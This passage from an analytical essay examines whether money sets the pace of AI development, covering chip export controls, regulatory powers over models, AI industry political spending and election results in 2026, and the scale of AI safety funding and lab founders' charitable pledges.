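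The United States has used this position against China. In October 2022 it banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia designed a slower version, the H800, to comply, but the United States banned that too a year after the first ban. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for the company but the ban on advanced chips was. This is direct evidence that capital alone does not set the pace, although DeepSeek's success shows that a determined lab can do a lot with fewer chips.

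The controls on chipmaking machines have lasted longer. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older equipment to make a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei in 2023, but the method is slow and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The Dutch refusal has probably delayed China by years, but it won't work indefinitely.

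Washington has been less consistent about chips. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. By August the government was granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. These revenue shares give the government a financial reason to allow more sales.

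Export rules have also done little to slow AI as a whole. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Shanghai goes to a buyer in Texas. A worldwide limit would be possible because so few factories make the chips, but the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to agree to limit sales to their own customers. So far they have used their control over chips to decide who gets them and haven't limited how many are made.

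### Restricting the models

Governments can also act on the models directly. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The regulator had a tiny fraction of OpenAI's money, but its order still made the company change its product. The order did not slow OpenAI's development, because the company could still train models in the United States.

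The European Union's AI Act grants stronger formal powers. Starting in August 2026, it lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. The threat of losing European customers could change how a company tests its models before release, but it would slow training only if the lost sales were worth more than the lead the company hoped to gain.

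The United States government has the most direct power over the leading American labs because they train most of their models in the country, but it has used that power lightly. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. The new law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a model. The Department of War punished Anthropic for setting limits by calling it a supply chain risk.

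A federal law could delay development itself, for example by imposing the wait Amodei has proposed before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Congress could pass such a law without anyone matching the industry's spending on chips, but it would have to go against a president who has rejected a slowdown and withstand the industry's spending on political campaigns.

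## Money spent on politics and on safety

Any law that slowed AI would have to pass despite the industry's political spending, which so far has been tiny compared with its spending on computing. AI committees spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The big four's planned capital spending for 2026 averages about $83 million an hour.

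Lobbying costs little more. Fortune (2026) reports that 11 technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, or $80 million a year at that rate. Fortune says they were spending more than ever, so their total for 2025 and 2026 together is probably below $160 million, unless they spent much more later in 2026. These figures cover all their federal lobbying, including on tax breaks and chip exports, so only part of the money concerned the pace of AI. They exclude state lobbying.

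Even a small budget pays for many lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in that quarter, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress.

### The political committees

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. The AI industry funds super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

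| Network | Main known funders | Announced or claimed | Found in federal filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | $140 million committed, at least $54 million spent | $37.3 million spent on 50 federal races |
| Public First | Anthropic (about $40 million to its parent nonprofit) | Over $63 million spent | $26.4 million spent by its two party arms |
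| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65 million given, $25 million refunded | Little, since they work mainly in state politics |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists donations from Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It reports that the Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million. That total probably counts $5 million twice, because the main committee passes money to its Democratic arm, Think Big. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that nearly all of Think Big's money came from the main committee. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, so it spent roughly $56–61 million. This is consistent with the "at least $54 million" in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The money not spent on federal candidates presumably paid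 for staff, issue advertising and state races, such as more than $2 million of ads for Byron Donalds in Florida's election for governor.

Public First's accounts are harder to reconcile. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts election spending by Public First's Democratic arm at $18.5 million, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts spending by its Republican arm at $7.9 million. The network says it spent more than twice the combined $26.4 million. It also sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI law, and its parent nonprofit can pay for issue advertising that does not appear in these filings. The gap is still large enough to justify using the filed figure when comparing the two sides.

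The parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic has barred the use of its money on federal elections, but this may have little effect. A nonprofit with $40 million from Anthropic for public education and $40 million from other donors for any purpose could fund all its education work with Anthropic's money and send the other donors' money to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, while super PACs do. Anthropic's staff have also given openly, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from them in May and June 2026, including $1 million from Amodei.

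Meta gave $65 million to four committees and has since taken back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing the New York Times. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra for governor. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by June 2026 from Innovation Council, a pro-AI group with a $100 million plan.

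Other political donors spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and the crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

### How the candidates did

A larger share of the industry side's candidates won. Of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%).

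These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because the networks chose whom to support. A committee that gives to ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect nine or ten victories even if its money changes nothing. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and says it buys loyalty as well as a better record. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Just before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

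Close races are a better test, and the industry did badly in them. In the general election, Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate. Reported sums range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. White also lists four Republican Senate candidates who together received a little over $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, and all four lost.

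By White's overall count, the side supported by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, and the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, so the total is mostly evidence about crypto.

The safety side lost close races too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent $1.6 million promoting the Republican Scott Singer and attacking a rival for the nomination. Leading the Future spent about $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Singer won the nomination but lost the general election to Moskowitz.

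National politics probably mattered more than any of this. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress, so Republicans backed by AI money would often have lost anyway. The two sides' advertising also competed with a large campaign against the technology industry. *The AI Election* (Tech Oversight, 2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, and cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on them. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology firms, and some of the advertisements may mention Big Tech only in passing. Still, $60 million is not far below the $79 million the AI networks spent, so voters in many places heard both messages.

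Voters were also receptive to the criticism. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The most closely watched contest was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had helped write New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its spending on federal candidates. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him, about 57% of what its two party arms together spent over the whole cycle.

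Bores came second, although the network supporting him had outspent the one attacking him by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will send someone with fairly similar views to Congress.

The attacks may have beaten Bores, which would support the argument from capital, but nobody can test whether he would have lost without the $8.2 million, and Lasher's connections may have been enough by themselves. Advertising does have a better chance of working in a primary than in a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on whom Americans choose in a general election, but can matter in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Leading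 the Future seems to have reasoned the same way. It spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

After Bores lost, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled another $25 million donation to Leading the Future, three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, also said he would not give again. Bores' defeat might still discourage other state politicians from writing AI laws, since few would want to face $8 million of hostile advertising. However, Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Wiener both won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

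### What one election cannot settle

Election results may be a poor measure of the AI industry's influence, because the industry wants votes in Congress and most of those are still to come. A political committee can lose races and still get the law it wants. The crypto industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and the next year Congress passed a law it wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Congress might have passed the law without that spending.

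The AI industry's task is easier than crypto's, because it mainly needs to stop laws from passing. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election. Some goodwill from members in safe seats of both parties may be enough for a network to block the bills it opposes.

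Spending can win a politician's goodwill without securing their agreement on policy. Donalds won in Florida with the network's support and then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI much more than they fear pro-AI spending.

The industry could also spend far more next time. Just 0.1% of the big four's planned capex is about $730 million, nine times what the AI networks spent on Congress in 2026. But more money might not help. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

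So the 2026 results count against a strong form of the argument from capital, that the industry buys the government it wants. They are much weaker evidence about a subtler form, that a modest amount of money and a lot of lobbying keep bills from reaching a vote.

### How much goes to AI safety

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending, but philanthropy is the easiest part to estimate. Donors gave roughly $110–130 million to AI safety in 2024, a little over half of it from Open Philanthropy. That organization, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It offered another $40 million for technical research in early 2025, so total giving has probably grown since.

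Three government institutes add about $100 million a year to philanthropic spending on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised its own C$50 million over five years. Philanthropy and government together spend around $220 million a year, close to the $200 million often quoted in online debates.

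The labs almost certainly spend more on safety than philanthropists and government institutes do, but how much more depends heavily on what counts as safety. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion. If two thirds of it went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, that comes to about $26 billion a year. Each 1% of that spent on safety would be $260 million, more than all the philanthropists and government institutes spend combined. Anthropic doesn't disclose the percentage, so the 5% and 20% in the table are only illustrations.

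| What counts as safety spending | Yearly amount | AI capex by the big four for each dollar of it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $0.12 billion | about $4,600 |
| Philanthropy and government institutes | $0.22 billion | about $2,500 |
| The same, plus Public First's claimed spending | $0.28 billion | about $2,000 |
| Philanthropy, institutes and 5% of Anthropic's research computing | $1.5 billion | about $360 |
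| Philanthropy, institutes and 20% of Anthropic's research computing | $5.5 billion | about $100 |

The last column uses the estimate of $550 billion for AI in 2026. If only a tenth of that goes to training new models, the ratio in the bottom row falls from 100 to 10. People who agree on every underlying fact could therefore say that AI investment exceeds safety spending by ten to one or by thousands to one.

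The broad definitions are hard to defend because much of labs' safety work also improves their products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop it, and it later turned a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. Counting that work as safety spending is reasonable, but it also sped up AI development. An outside test for dangerous capabilities has no such commercial benefit, so a dollar given to an evaluator may add more safety than a dollar in a lab's safety budget.

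Labs can also withdraw their own funding for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received its full share. Mhdempsey expects shareholders to increase the pressure to withdraw such resources, because the best safety plans would use a lab's most capable model for research just when investors want that model used for products. So far Anthropic has done the opposite, moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work within two weeks of its listing.

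### Pledged, transferred and spent

Lab shares could soon fund much more safety work than all these donors and governments do. The Anthropic founders' pledge alone would be worth almost $120 billion, based on Khaleej Times' figure for the value of their stakes at the offer price. Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation together hold even more, but only a small part of this wealth has reached people working on safety.

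| Source | Pledged or available | Legally transferred to charity | Known spending on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | About $120 billion at the offer price | No public total | No public total |
| Anthropic's staff | Options and promised shares worth about $350 billion on 4 December, of which staff choose how much to give | Enough for a $2 billion matching charge in one quarter | No public total |
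| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion promised for health and AI resilience | A stake worth about $276 billion, which it already owns | Small beside the promise |

A founder who pledges money can usually change the timing or purpose of the gift, but can't take the money back after transferring it. Many wealthy Americans give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants later. The fund has no legal deadline for paying the money out, so a donation can be complete for tax purposes years before it funds any researcher's salary.

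Anthropic's matching programme gives a rough idea of how much its staff have given. The company has advertised a one-for-one match on donated shares, and it offered early employees three dollars for each dollar they gave. If the $2 billion charge equals the value of the matching gifts, staff gave between $0.7 billion and $2 billion themselves. They chose the charities, and many probably support global health or animal welfare as well as AI safety.

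The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't need to wait for donations. Its $25 billion commitment is divided between medical research and "AI resilience", a programme meant to help society cope with risks from advanced AI. OpenAI set no deadline for spending the money when it announced the commitment in October 2025. If half went to resilience over ten years, the programme would receive $1.25 billion a year, nearly six times what philanthropists and governments spend on safety. The foundation's first large round of grants, about $40 million in December 2025, went mainly to community nonprofits.

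Turning shares into cash is slow. At $83 each, the founders' pledge equals about 1.45 billion shares, compared with 1.13 billion in Anthropic's public offering. Selling them quickly would more than double the number available to trade and could push the price down sharply. Insiders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing. After that, they still can't trade on important news the public hasn't heard, which at an AI lab could include what an unreleased model can do. Giving the shares to a charity avoids the founders' own restrictions, but the charity still has to sell them in the same market.

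The value of the pledge also changes with the share price. It was worth about $107 billion at the price of 25 November and about $182 billion at the price of 4 December, a rise of roughly $75 billion in nine days, during which no one gave any money away. The cash portion is much smaller. The pledged share of the founders' $2 billion from the listing is $1.6 billion before tax, which is still enough to pay for all the safety work done by philanthropists and governments for seven years.

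### Donors who profit from faster AI

These donors have a conflict of interest. They become richer, and have more to give, when AI advances and Anthropic's shares rise. A 10% fall from the offer price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by $12 billion. If a campaign for a long pause looked likely to succeed, its backers could lose far more.

The conflict affects older safety donors too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's first large funders, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, and later moved his stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei. A researcher who hopes for money from these people has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, and a donor may sincerely find criticism of the company less convincing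 than an outsider would, though none of this shows that anyone made a bad grant.

Critics of Anthropic's political giving suspect that the rules Public First supports would benefit the company's business, according to Citation Needed. Anthropic said it gave because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, WYSU (2026) reports.

The best reply is that these donors can pay for work that few others will. Customers don't buy research into whether a model is deceiving its developers, and few governments fund it on a large scale. The research is just as useful even if its funder is getting rich from AI. This reply is convincing for technical research, since other scientists can check the results, but weaker for policy work, where the choice of which question to fund matters more. A donor with Anthropic shares will more readily support testing rules that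 Anthropic already follows than a campaign to stop its next training run.

Founders could reduce their conflict of interest by giving their shares early to funds that sell them, buy a broad mix of other assets and let independent people choose the grants. Selling quickly matters because a charity that keeps its Anthropic shares has the same conflict as the donor.

### What the money could buy

American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. If the founders put their full $120 billion into such foundations, the payout would be about $6 billion a year, 27 times what philanthropists and government institutes now spend on AI safety. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even $1 billion a year would be more than four times current spending.

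$1 billion would pay for 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, including computing. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, nearly half of them on policy and other non-technical work. Finding another 1,000 good researchers would be harder than paying them, partly because the labs want the same people. Anthropic's shares and options for staff average $66 million per employee, which no charity can match.

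Evaluation and security may be easier to expand. Independent testers such as METR need far less staff and computing than labs do because they don't train frontier models. If labs admit outside evaluators as they have promised, charities could pay the evaluators so that they don't depend on the companies they inspect. Grants could also fund free tools that any lab could use to protect its models from theft, which would help careful labs without slowing them down.

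Safety donors could match the industry most easily in advocacy. A billion dollars is more than twelve times what the AI networks spent on Congress in 2026. That election's results suggest that much of the money would be wasted if spent on television advertisements for candidates who were going to win or lose anyway. Some of it might do more good paying for staff who can draft workable laws and explain them to legislators, since a law can restrict every company at once and its supporters don't have to outspend the industry.

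Money on this scale could not buy out the industry. The founders' $120 billion equals two months of the big four's planned capital spending. At about $50 billion a gigawatt, they could buy 2.4 gigawatts of computing and leave it switched off, but that is less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone had arranged by October 2025. Chipmakers would treat the purchase as extra demand and build more factories. Buying shares would work no better. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's whole stake would bring the total to about $400 billion, or 12% of Alphabet's value in November. Alphabet's founders could still outvote the new owners.
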